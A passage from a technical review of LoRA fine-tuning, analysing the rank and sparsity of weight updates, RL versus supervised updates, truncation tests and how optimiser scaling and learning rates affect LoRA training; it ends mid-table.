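With more than one trained number, the update to each matrix is a weighted sum of d random matrices, and the sum could in principle have a lower rank than its parts. Counting dimensions shows how much lower. The set of 1024 × 1024 matrices of rank r or less has (1024 − r)² fewer dimensions than the full space. If d is no larger than that difference, a random d-dimensional family almost surely contains no such matrix apart from zero. For d = 774, the figure for RoBERTa-Large on QQP, every non-zero update in the family then has a rank of at least 997 out of 1,024. This calculation assumes that P has independent random entries. The Fastfood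 transform is more structured, so the result is only a guide to that experiment. The updates that supported the second step of the argument were therefore probably close to full rank.

A low intrinsic dimension does make a low-rank solution more likely, but for a different reason. Suppose that an update to one matrix succeeds whenever it meets d linear conditions, such as "these entries sum to 1". If any update meets them all, then so does one whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ d. The proof starts from any solution and reduces its rank:

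1. Write the solution as UΣVᵀ, where Σ is the r × r diagonal matrix of its non-zero singular values and the columns of U and V are the output and input directions.
2. Add tUSVᵀ, where t is a number and S is a symmetric r × r matrix. S has r(r + 1)/2 entries that can vary freely. If that is more than d, some non-zero S leaves all d conditions satisfied for every t.
3. For some value of t, the matrix Σ + tS loses rank, so the new solution U(Σ + tS)Vᵀ has a lower rank than the old one.
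4. Repeat until r(r + 1)/2 is no larger than d.

If a problem with 774 conditions has any solution, it must have one of rank 38 or less. A search within a random family of 774 dimensions would find a solution to the same problem of rank 997 or more. In a real network the conditions are not linear in the weights, so the argument makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it.

An update can also have full rank by design with few trained numbers. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, so the first row fixes all the others. Such a matrix can still have full rank, as the identity matrix does. Sehanobish, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Unrestricted-Rank Matrices for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, replaced LoRA's product BA with circulant and similar matrices. In a small test with a 64 × 64 matrix, a rank-one adapter fitted a spiral-shaped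 dataset poorly, while these matrices did about as well as full fine-tuning with, by their account, no more trained weights than the adapter. They also reported accuracy 5 to 7% above LoRA's on a range of image datasets. They claim that nothing justifies a low-rank limit, because true updates are generally not low-rank. That doesn't follow, since a low-rank update can perform well without resembling the one full fine-tuning would have produced.

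Much of the literature treats the two ideas as one. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of fine-tuning methods, describes the random projections of Aghajanyan and colleagues as updates in a "low-rank subspace". *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) measures intrinsic dimension by counting the trained weights in LoRA adapters. This count can be very different from the number a random projection gives.

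### Three claims about low-rank solutions

"Fine-tuning is low-rank" can mean three things, none of which implies the next: that a good low-rank solution exists, that LoRA's training finds one, or that full fine-tuning reaches one without a limit on rank.

*Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) makes the existence claim precise by defining "LoRA-based intrinsic dimension" as the smallest rank r for which some B and A bring the loss to within a chosen tolerance of a target, such as the loss after full fine-tuning. One successful run at rank r proves that a solution exists for that model, task and tolerance, but a failed run doesn't prove that none exists, because training may have missed it.

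The GPT-3 experiments showed that a low-rank update can be enough for a few tasks from 2021, and recent work has extended this result to harder tasks. Thinking Machines reported in 2025 that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at r = 1. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) limited both the rank of the update and the number of trained parameters. They took the top r singular directions of each pretrained matrix, placed a weighted sum of fixed random r × r matrices between them, and trained only the few weights in that sum. The rank of such an update can't exceed r, and with reinforcement learning, training as few as 13 numbers substantially raised a model's score on school mathematics problems.

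A good low-rank solution is less certain to exist when there is more to learn. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA at common ranks performed worse than full fine-tuning on code. Either no good solution of that rank existed, or training failed to find one. One could test this by reducing the full fine-tuning update to its r strongest directions, where r is LoRA's rank, and evaluating the model again. If it still performs as well, a good rank-r solution exists and training with LoRA failed to find it.

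The second claim, that training finds a good solution, needs evidence of repeated success across random starts and settings, or a theorem about the training process. Successful LoRA runs support it directly because each found its solution by ordinary training. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails Loudly* (2025) studies the training loss plus a penalty favouring low rank. It proves that, under certain smoothness conditions on the loss, training either reaches the best possible solution or ends at a conspicuously large update. The analysis assumes that the best solution has low rank, so it supports the second claim only where the first already holds.

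The third claim is about full fine-tuning, so LoRA runs can't test it. Testing it requires measuring the unrestricted update, preferably where LoRA and full fine-tuning perform equally well. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had shown that ordinary training stays within a low-dimensional space, though they believed that experiments pointed to this. Shuttleworth and colleagues knew of no earlier work comparing the rank of the two kinds of update at equal performance, so they compared them. The two methods reached similar accuracy with structurally different weights, and the full updates had a far higher effective rank.

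*Behemoth* (2026) gives further reason to distinguish the first claim from the third. It fine-tuned a small model on synthetic data to change facts the model had learned, then counted the singular directions that held 95% of each full fine-tuning update. After a single edit, the count was under 40 out of 256. Training only some of the model's blocks lowered it further, in some cases by a factor of ten. Because updates of very different rank gave similar results, the paper concluded that the rank of a full update is not a helpful guide to choosing r for LoRA.

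Later work has supported the first claim for many tasks and the second in most of those cases, but not the third as it stands. A weaker version of the third could still be true. *QuanTA* attributes part of the high rank of full updates to random changes that have no effect on the task. If so, a low-rank part of the update might account for all of the improvement on the task.

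## What a full-rank update does and does not show

Full fine-tuning usually changes a weight matrix in every available direction, if only slightly. This almost always happens when nothing limits the update, since a random matrix has full rank with probability one. Many real updates also have a high 90% rank and a high effective rank. However, a high rank by any of these measures does not establish that the training needed all those directions. Testing that requires removing some of them and checking whether the model still works.

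### Updates from continued pretraining

Biderman and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on Python code and decomposed the updates at eight points between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens. At the first point, the 90% rank was already 10 to 100 times the ranks commonly used for LoRA, and it rose as training went on. It was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, and the first and last layers seemed to have lower ranks than the middle ones. The researchers suggest that these high ranks may explain some cases where LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning.

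They also examined one 4096 × 4096 attention matrix in layer 26. About 2,000 directions accounted for 90% of the squared size of the original matrix, and about as many did for the tuned matrix. The update's singular values decreased in a similar way. They wrote that there is "nothing extraordinary" about the spectra (lists of singular values), because adding a little independent Gaussian noise to a weight matrix produces similar ones.

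A full-rank update could be mostly noise, but its spectrum can't establish that, because singular values measure only the strength of each direction and not what it does. The original weight matrix has a similar spectrum, yet it holds part of what the model learned in pretraining.

Biderman and colleagues also note that they analysed only continued pretraining, and that updates from instruction fine-tuning may have lower rank. They add that rebuilding the update accurately may require a higher rank than performing the task requires.

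### A strong signal in weak noise

An artificial example shows how far apart those last two ranks can be. Suppose that a 4096 × 4096 update is

ΔW = uvᵀ + N

where u and v are columns of length one and N is noise, with independent normal entries of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001. The signal uvᵀ has rank one and strength 1.

- The strongest noise direction has a singular value of about 2 × 0.001 × √4096 = 0.128. The signal is nearly eight times as strong.
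- The squared size of the noise is about 4096² × 0.001² = 16.8, and that of the signal is 1. The signal therefore holds 1/17.8 of the total, or 5.6%.
- The 90% rank is about 2,050, because nearly all the squared size is spread over thousands of weak directions.

Changing only the noise level changes the measured rank enormously.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Signal's share of the squared size | 90% rank | Effective rank |
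|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 96% | 1 | about 2,250 |
| 0.0001 | 86% | about 400 | about 2,800 |
| 0.001 | 5.6% | about 2,050 | about 3,300 |

The signal is the same in every row, so a 90% rank that rises during training could reflect either more learning or more accumulated noise.

The noise's effect on the model depends on the inputs. At the highest noise level, an input of length one along v gets a correction of length 1 from the signal and about 0.064 from the noise. A random input of the same length has a component of only about 0.016 along v, so the signal contributes about 0.016 while the noise still contributes about 0.064. If the task's inputs have a substantial component along v, the single strong direction largely determines the result despite its small share of the update's squared size.

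Keeping only the strongest singular direction of ΔW discards 94% of the matrix's squared size but recovers the signal almost perfectly. By a standard result on random matrices, the cosine between u and the recovered output direction is about 0.998. The truncation fails for signals of strength below about 0.064 (0.001 × √4096), because they don't produce a singular value that stands out from the noise. Noise from real training is not independent across entries, so these figures illustrate the problem and don't describe any actual model.

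### Sparse updates with nearly full rank

Studies have described reinforcement learning (RL) updates in three ways that seem to conflict. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten published models, all trained without adapters, before and after RL. The paper counted weights as unchanged if they had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of each model's weights were unchanged after RL, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

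For four of the models they also calculated the average rank of the update matrices, as a percentage of the highest possible rank.

| Model | Training method | Weights unchanged | Average rank of the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 99.8% |
| Eurus 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | KTO | 81.2% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 99.4% |

PRIME and GRPO score answers that the model generates during training. DPO and KTO learn from a fixed set of answers already marked as better or worse, so they count as RL only in a loose sense.

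An update can be sparse (mostly zeros) and still have full rank. The 4096 × 4096 identity matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so 99.98% of its entries are zero, yet its rank is 4,096. The percentages in the last column are based on algebraic rank, which counts even directions in which the update is very small.

Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained two models from the start, changing only the weights that had moved in the first run. The model retrained with PRIME solved 72.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training. The model retrained with DPO averaged 41.9 across five tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 40.3 after ordinary training. Changing those weights alone was therefore enough to learn the task, but the experiment doesn't show how many directions within those weights mattered.

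### What rounding does to sparsity and rank

The models in that study store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If training moves such a weight by less than half that distance, rounding restores the old value. Near 0.001, the spacing is 0.0000076, so rounding preserves much smaller changes.

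In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this rounding makes RL updates look sparser than they are. When they raised the learning rate, which made each change larger, most of the sparsity disappeared. They think rounding is only part of the explanation, because the training software does its internal sums at higher precision. In their view, RL consistently makes its larger changes in particular regions of each matrix, and rounding hides the small changes elsewhere.

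They also object to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001. Under that rule, a weight near 0.001 counts as unchanged even if it moves to the neighbouring bfloat16 number, and so does a weight that doubles from one millionth to two millionths. Their own test is equivalent to checking whether the stored number is exactly the same. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the fixed tolerance to two of the same models, so their results show how much the choice of test matters.

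| Model | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, exact comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | 70.3% | 45.5% |

With the exact comparison, Zhu and colleagues still found a clear difference between the objectives. RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19%. This difference doesn't always hold. With the fixed tolerance, Wu and colleagues list one supervised model with 60% of its weights unchanged and one RL model with 47%.

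Rounding can also raise the rank of an update. Suppose a computer stores only whole numbers, and training adds the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) to a matrix of whole numbers. The second row is two thirds of the first, so the exact update has rank one. After rounding, the stored update has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Its rank is two, and one of the four weights hasn't changed. A stored update can therefore be sparse and nearly full-rank even if the exact update was low-rank. This doesn't show that the exact update was low-rank, but it makes the algebraic rank of the stored update very weak evidence about the rank of the exact one.

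### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues also claim that RL avoids the main directions of the original matrix W. To test this, they rebuilt W from its strongest singular directions and called the entries with the largest absolute values in the rebuilt matrix principal weights. The weights that RL visibly changed were principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often.

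Rounding could produce part of this pattern, because a small update can change a small weight but be rounded away on a large one, and principal weights tend to be large. Zhu and colleagues found that the overlap dropped further when they left out the principal weights that were also small, as the rounding explanation also predicts. In another test, they rotated matrices in two layers without altering the model's outputs, and the positions of the changed weights in those layers then matched those from an ordinary run only at chance level. But the rotation changes both the size and the role of every entry, so either explanation would predict the mismatch.

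They also report that RL barely alters the leading singular values and directions of W, while supervised fine-tuning alters them much more. No singular value of W can change by more than the spectral norm of ΔW, so any sufficiently small update barely changes them, whatever its direction. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured an average update norm of 10.75 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.01 for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. A fair comparison of direction would need updates of similar size.

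A training experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives better support. They ran RL while freezing different parts of the model. When they trained only the half of the weights that ranked as most principal, the model moved away from its starting behaviour slowly and ended up worse. When they trained only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, the model closely followed ordinary RL and reached similar accuracy. So RL can work without updating many of the principal weights, regardless of why it visibly changes few of them.

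### One direction that recovers the gain

Cai and colleagues decomposed the update ΔW for each weight matrix and kept only its largest singular component. They scaled this rank-one matrix up to the Frobenius norm of the full update and added it to the original weights. The resulting models scored almost as well as the fully trained ones on mathematics and science tests.

The three accounts are compatible. Zhu and colleagues compare the changes with the strong directions of the original matrix W, whereas Cai and colleagues look for the strong directions of the update ΔW. For example, suppose W is diag(3, 2, 1) and ΔW is diag(0.0001, 0.0001, 0.1). The update leaves six of the nine entries unchanged and has full algebraic rank, as in the results of Mukherjee and colleagues. It mainly affects the weakest direction of W, away from the principal ones. Adding only its strongest component to W gives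 diag(3, 2, 1.1), almost exactly the tuned matrix.

In the real models, the strongest component was far less dominant. Cai and colleagues report its share of the update's norm and that of the top 1% of directions. The table lists these shares alongside calculated values for pure noise in a 4096 × 4096 matrix. The last column gives the factor by which the strongest component would have to grow to match the norm of the whole update.

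| Update | Strongest direction | Top 1% of directions | Enlargement of the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 3.1% | about 20% | 32 times |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.7% | 27.7% | 13 times |
| RL (DAPO) | 19.3% | 36.5% | 5.2 times |

Cai and colleagues describe RL updates as approximately low-rank. These updates are more concentrated than the supervised ones, but a 19.3% share of the norm is only 3.7% (0.193²) of the squared norm. The top 1% of directions hold about 13% of the squared norm. No other 1% can hold more, so reaching 90% takes at least 7% of the directions, or roughly 280 in a matrix of this size. This isn't a low-rank update by the measure that Biderman and colleagues used.

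### Whether the enlargement biases the result

Because the experiment enlarges the component fivefold, it tests whether the model can work without the other directions when one direction compensates for their loss. Testing whether the other directions contributed anything would require keeping the component at its trained strength.

In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues multiplied the enlarged component by a number λ. Accuracy rose quickly with λ, then levelled off and peaked near 0.7. The average share for DAPO corresponds to a trained strength of λ = 0.19, so the best result came at between three and four times that strength. The researchers also tried the other singular components one at a time, and several of the stronger ones improved reasoning considerably. This is consistent with several directions pushing the model the same way, where a stronger push along one can replace the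 rest. These results show that a good rank-one update exists and that its direction can be computed from the full update. They don't show that this component, at its trained strength, accounted for the whole gain.

The reported ratio also makes the recovery look more complete than it is. Cai and colleagues divide the rank-one model's accuracy by that of the fully trained model, and report an average of 99.17%. But the model could already solve many of the problems before training. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base scored 73.9% on a mathematics test before training and 88.5% after RL. With those scores, the untrained model would have a ratio of 84%, and a model with a ratio of 99% would have recovered about 94% of the gain from training.

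One experiment by Cai and colleagues avoids this problem because the model could barely do the task at the start. They trained a four-billion-weight model to play simplified poker against copies of itself and tested it against another language model. The trained model won 3% of its games after the first twentieth of training and 65% at the end. It won 62% when they replaced the final update with its enlarged rank-one version.

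The same procedure failed for supervised fine-tuning. The strongest component alone gave 2.5% of the fully trained model's accuracy on a mathematics test, and the strongest half of the directions gave 12%. Enlargement can't be the only cause, because if the singular values fall off roughly as they do in noise, the top half of the directions already holds about 94% of the norm and needs enlarging by only 6%. The scores are also too low to measure how many directions the new skill uses, since the model before fine-tuning would have scored much higher. Evidently, applying only part of a large supervised update can damage the model.

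### One direction through time

Wei and colleagues obtained a similar result without enlarging the updates, but they used "rank-1" in a different sense. They trained three models with GRPO for 500 steps and saved the weights after every step. For each m × n weight matrix, they wrote each saved update as a row of mn numbers and stacked the rows into a table. The table's strongest singular direction is the main line along which the matrix moved during training. They then replaced every update with its projection onto that line, which never lengthens the update. The models kept nearly all of their gain in mathematics.

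The direction of the main line, reshaped into an m × n matrix, can have any rank up to full. The earlier updates tR, for example, had full rank even though t was the only trained number. The experiment is therefore evidence that RL moves the weights in a nearly constant direction, but it does not establish the rank of the update.

A nearly constant direction makes it possible to predict the result of training from its early steps. Wei and colleagues extrapolated in a straight line from the first 15% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's training and reached 71.6% on the mathematics test, compared with 71.5% for full training and 48.2% for the untrained model. They also tested the prediction method of Cai and colleagues, which, unlike theirs, uses a rank-one update for each matrix. It reached 67.3%, or about 82% of the gain from full training. On two larger models it recovered 76% to 78% of the gain. The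 shortfall may come partly from prediction errors and partly from cutting the rank.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, found straight-line forecasts less reliable. They used ten saved versions of a model to forecast the strongest component of the updates in the next five. For more than half of the updates, a straight-line forecast did worse than guessing the average. This doesn't directly contradict the more optimistic results, because the strongest component of each separate update can vary more than a single line fitted to the whole of training.

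Chen and colleagues also tracked the "energy ratio", the largest singular value divided by the sum of them all. It rose early in training and was higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The name suggests squared singular values, but the formula doesn't square them, so weak directions count for much more. In the signal-and-noise example at the highest noise level, the signal accounts for 5.6% of the squared size, but its energy ratio is only 0.45%. LoRA's higher ratio is also partly due to its rank limit. With r = 16, there are at most 16 non-zero singular values, so the ratio can't fall below 1/16, or 6.25%, whatever the model learns.

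### Merging models trained by RL

Merging combines two tuned versions of the same model without further training, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. It tests whether their updates are compatible. Wu and colleagues merged two 7-billion-weight models trained by RL and two trained by supervised fine-tuning, and tested them on grade-school mathematics problems. With each merging method they tried, the merged supervised model did better than its parents' average and the merged RL model did worse. (The supervised parents had fairly low scores to begin with, which left more room for improvement.)

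The updates of RL-trained models were also nearly at right angles to each other in every layer. Wu and colleagues conclude that separate runs find different "shortcuts" to the same skill, but the angles alone don't establish this. If two updates both contain the signal uvᵀ from the earlier example, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.001, the cosine between them is only about 0.056, even though the learned signal is the same in both.

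The failed merge is more informative. Averaging those two artificial updates would keep the shared signal at full strength and halve the squared size of the noise, so the merged model should do at least as well as its parents. If each model relied on a different signal, averaging would halve each signal, which could explain the drop in accuracy. The result therefore counts against a shared strong direction plus harmless noise, at least for this pair of models.

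Separate RL runs can still change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared which weights changed in one layer's query matrix across five runs from the same starting model. For each pair of runs, on average, 58% of the weights changed by either run were changed by both, compared with 43% expected by chance. Two updates can change the same weights and be at right angles to each other, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are.

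### Truncating the update

A truncation test keeps the k strongest directions of an update, adds them to the original matrix and measures what the model can do. Some details decide whether the result means anything:

- The kept directions should first have their trained strength. Varying their strength is a separate experiment.
- The score of the untrained model has to appear alongside the others, so that readers can see how much of the gain came back.
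- The remainder of the update needs its own test. If the top directions and the remainder can each produce the gain alone, neither was strictly necessary.
- A random update with the same norm helps to show whether the chosen directions matter, or whether any change of that size would have a similar effect.

The choice of test also matters. Cai and colleagues gave an untrained model the first 20 tokens of answers written by the rank-one model and let it finish them. Its accuracy came close to that of the fully trained model. Much of the gain on mathematics problems therefore depended on how an answer starts, and a rank-one update may be enough to change that. Success on such problems is weak evidence of what else the discarded directions contain, such as details of individual training examples.

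If the code-trained Llama models kept their coding improvement after their updates were truncated to LoRA's rank, that would show that LoRA's training had missed a good solution. If the improvement needed a thousand directions, high rank would more plausibly explain LoRA's weaker results. This would still be unproven, because the useful signal might be too weak to stand out among the leading singular values, and training an adapter at a low rank from the start could still produce a different solution.

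## How writing the update as a product changes training

An adapter can have enough rank to represent a good solution and still train differently from full fine-tuning. Training updates A and B rather than ΔW itself, so each change in ΔW depends on the current values of A and B as well as on the data.

### The gradients of A and B

Training lowers a loss, which for a language model is usually the average negative log-probability of the target tokens. The gradient G of a weight matrix has the same shape as the matrix, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding weight increases. Plain gradient descent subtracts ηG from the matrix at each step, where the learning rate η is a small number that the user picks.

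In LoRA the layer uses W′ = W + sBA, with s = α/r. A small change dB in B changes W′ by s(dB)A. To find the change in the loss, multiply each entry of that matrix by the matching entry of G and add up the products. Collecting the terms that contain each entry of dB gives the gradient of B, and the same method works for A:

gradient of B = sGAᵀ

gradient of A = sBᵀG

Each step subtracts η times these gradients from B and A. Multiplying out the new product gives

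change in ΔW = −ηs²(GAᵀA + BBᵀG) + η²s³G(BA)ᵀG

whereas full fine-tuning would change ΔW by −ηG.

B starts at zero, so on the first step the gradient of A is zero and only B moves. The weights change by −ηs²GA₀ᵀA₀, where A₀ is the random starting value of A. If the rows of A₀ have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying G by A₀ᵀA₀ projects each row of G onto the space spanned by the rows of A₀, removing the part outside it. Long random rows are nearly at right angles and nearly equal in length, so at ordinary ranks the first step is close to a constant times this projection of G.

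For example, let G have rows (4, 2) and (2, 6), with A₀ = (1, 0), s = 1 and η = 0.1. In the first step, full fine-tuning changes all four weights, including the bottom-right one by −0.6. LoRA changes only the first column, by −0.4 and −0.2. If G stays the same, the second step moves A to (1.2, 0.2), and the second column starts to change.

Writing the update as a product changes training even without a rank limit. Take a single weight w + ba that starts with b = 0 and a = 1, and suppose its gradient stays at −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, training the weight directly raises it by 1.0 in ten steps and by 2.0 in twenty. Training a and b instead raises it by 1.65 in ten steps and by 11.3 in twenty, because each number grows faster as the other gets larger. Thinking Machines describes this as an implicit schedule in which the effective learning rate rises as B grows. By the end of its full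 runs, B had a larger spectral norm than A.

Training can also stop where full fine-tuning would not, because A and B stop moving when GAᵀ and BᵀG are both zero, even if G is not. *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that gradient descent on A and B approaches such a stationary point, with a bound that shrinks as 1/log T after T steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves a bound of this form, though actual training may be much faster.

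### Why the optimiser decides between 1/r and 1/√r

Most LoRA training uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so each weight moves by roughly η per step, whether its gradient is large or small. This changes how s should depend on the rank.

BA is the sum of r pieces, each a column of B times the matching row of A. Under plain gradient descent, the first change in each column of B contains a factor s, and the layer multiplies the product by s again, so the total contribution of the r pieces is proportional to s²r. Adam removes the factor s from the gradient, so the total is proportional to sr instead. The table compares the expected first update at rank 64 with that at rank 4, averaged over random choices of A₀.

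| Multiplier s | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| α/r | 1/16 as large | the same |
| α/√r | the same | 4 times as large |
| constant | 16 times as large | 16 times as large |

With Adam and the usual α/r scaling, the early learning curves should therefore be nearly the same at every rank. Thinking Machines found them so close that its researchers worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank. The curves for ranks 16 and 256 separated later in training.

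Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argues for scaling by α/√r instead, which is known as rank-stabilised LoRA or rsLoRA. The proof requires that, as the rank grows very large, the adapter's outputs and the gradients it passes back neither grow without limit nor vanish. Only a factor proportional to 1/√r meets that requirement, but the proof assumes plain gradient descent.

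Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analyse a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by exactly η. For a layer of width n, they find that each step changes the adapter's output in proportion to the larger of ηsr and η²srn. The second term appears once A has also begun to move. With s = 1/r, the rank cancels from both terms, so the best learning rate should not depend on the rank. With a constant s, the second term makes the best rate fall as 1/√r, so quadrupling the rank halves it. Their experiments with AdamW, a common version of Adam, broadly fit both predictions on models for text and images.

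A scaling factor of 1/√r is the natural choice for plain gradient descent at high rank. With Adam, 1/r already keeps early training steady across ranks. A user might still prefer 1/√r with Adam to give high-rank adapters larger updates, but this also changes how fast they train.

### Four settings with two effects

At a given rank, a LoRA user can choose α, the learning rates of A and B, and the size of A's random starting entries. Thinking Machines shows that two of these four choices are redundant under Adam. For any positive p and q, the following changes leave the whole training run the same:

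- divide α by pq;
- multiply A's starting entries and A's learning rate by p;
- multiply B's learning rate by q.

After these changes, A is p times as large as before at every step and B is q times as large, so αBA is the same. The gradients change in size, but Adam divides that out. (The exact result assumes that Adam's small stabilising constant is zero, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, would also need adjusting.)

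Two combinations of the settings stay the same under every such change. The first is α × (starting size of A) × (learning rate of B), which sets the size of the earliest updates. The second is (starting size of A) / (learning rate of A), which sets how many steps it takes to change A substantially.

Doubling α therefore has the same effect as doubling B's learning rate alone. Most users give A and B one shared rate, and doubling that also makes A change faster, so α and the shared rate are not interchangeable. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* reports that raising α works better than raising the learning rate, and that the best α grows roughly as the square root of the rank. The equivalence between α and B's learning rate allows for such a difference but doesn't imply which would work better.

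### A learning rate about ten times higher

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The two main supervised datasets were Tulu3, for instruction following, and OpenThoughts3, for reasoning. LoRA ranks ranged from 1 to 512, with α = 32. Each run used a constant learning rate, which the researchers tuned separately for each condition to avoid testing one method at a rate chosen for another.

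On Tulu3, high-rank LoRA reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning, but its best learning rate was ten times higher. That rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, and was somewhat lower at rank 1. A sweep over 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a fitted ratio of 9.8 between LoRA's best learning rate and full fine-tuning's, regardless of model width. In runs under about 100 steps, a ratio of 15 seemed to work better, although the company calls that evidence anecdotal. This would make sense, since B starts at zero and has less time to grow in a short run.

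Thinking Machines could not explain the measured ratio of ten. One attempt treats a full-rank adapter as equivalent to full fine-tuning and predicts a ratio of n/(2α), where n is the model's width. This gives 64 for n = 4096 and α = 32. The predicted ratio also doubles when the width doubles, but the measured ratio does not.

An independent test supports a large ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not the exact figure. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four commercial datasets, using 5,000 examples from each. With r = 64 and α = 32, the best rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every model size, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, which was near 0.00003. The rates they tested were about a factor of three apart,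 so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 100. O'Neill and colleagues also lowered the rate gradually during each run. When they kept it constant on an 8-billion-weight model, LoRA did worse than with the falling rate at 0.001 but about equally well at 0.0003, so the schedule may explain part of the difference from Thinking Machines.

Their results are slightly less favourable to LoRA. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss on held-out data in all 72 matched comparisons. The differences were small, and LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the untrained model.

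Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and training software, repeated part of the work using reinforcement learning on a model with 3 billion weights. Over 500 steps, a rank-one adapter with a learning rate of 0.00001 matched the reward curve of full fine-tuning at 0.000001. The company chose both rates in advance, so the run shows that a tenfold ratio can work, but not that it is the best ratio.

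The ratio also depends on which matrix starts at zero. When Chen and colleagues gave B the random entries, started A at zero and set s to 1, the best LoRA learning rate was about the same at every rank and, for most of their models, close to the best rate for full fine-tuning. The need for a much higher learning rate therefore comes from LoRA's usual starting values and multiplier, not from low rank itself.

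According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, part of the documentation for its training service, people often ignore the ratio. They keep their old learning rate when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA, and mistakenly conclude that LoRA works poorly.

### The penalty for large batches

The batch size is the number of examples over which training averages the gradient before each step. Thinking Machines varied it on a 10,000-example subset of OpenThoughts3. At a batch size of 32, the gap in loss between LoRA and full fine-tuning was small and shrank during training. At larger batch sizes, LoRA's loss stayed higher, and the gap grew with the batch size. Raising the rank did not reduce the gap.

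Raising the rank did not help, so the company attributes the gap to training a product of matrices, though it gives no detailed mechanism. One possible cause is that larger batches mean fewer steps, which leaves B little time to grow from zero. A single pass over 10,000 examples takes 313 steps at a batch size of 32 but only 40 at 256. Both methods reached their lowest loss at small batch sizes, so the gap may matter little when users can choose the batch size.

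Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, confirmed that batch size affects accuracy in much the same way at every rank from 32 to 256. They trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics problems and searched for the best learning rate at each batch size. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, so they dispute the advice that smaller is always better. With larger datasets, they could also use larger batches before accuracy fell. They compared only LoRA runs, so their results don't show whether large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

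### What a comparison of ranks measures

If two ranks give different results at a single learning rate, that learning rate may suit one of them better. If they give the same result, training may have been too short for a difference to appear. Comparing how much the model forgets at each rank has the same problem, because α also affects forgetting.

Hu and colleagues found that rank 64 did no better than rank 1 on GPT-3. Kalajdzievski argued that they had compared ranks at a single α, and that dividing the update by r had slowed learning at high rank and hidden the benefit of higher rank. Kalajdzievski then trained Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples at ranks from 4 to 2048, all with a learning rate of 0.00005. Every rank reached a similar loss with the usual 1/r scaling, but higher ranks did better with 1/√r.

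That experiment changed more than the rank. It used AdamW, for which 1/r already keeps the early updates about equal across ranks. Switching to 1/√r doubled the multiplier at rank 4 but made it 45 times larger at rank 2048. By the invariance above, this is nearly the same as training ordinary rank-2048 LoRA with a learning rate 45 times higher for B. That would help if the original learning rate of 0.00005 was too low. It was too low at rank 4, where a separate search found that a rate ten times higher, 0.0005, worked best.

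At that better learning rate, rank 4 reached a perplexity of 1.863, compared with 1.836 for rank 2048 with 1/√r. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) The remaining difference suggests that the higher rank helped a little, although the search at rank 4 was coarse. Much of the apparent advantage of high rank may have come from faster training. Kalajdzievski also did not search for the best learning rate at rank 2048 with the usual 1/r, so the experiment can't show that high rank needs 1/√r.

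Similar problems affect comparisons between versions of LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of the 64 papers they examined on LoRA variants presented results at a fixed learning rate. They then tuned the rate separately for plain LoRA and for PiSSA, a variant that starts A and B from the strongest singular directions of the original matrix. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B on mathematics problems, with r = 128 and a batch size of 64.

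| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
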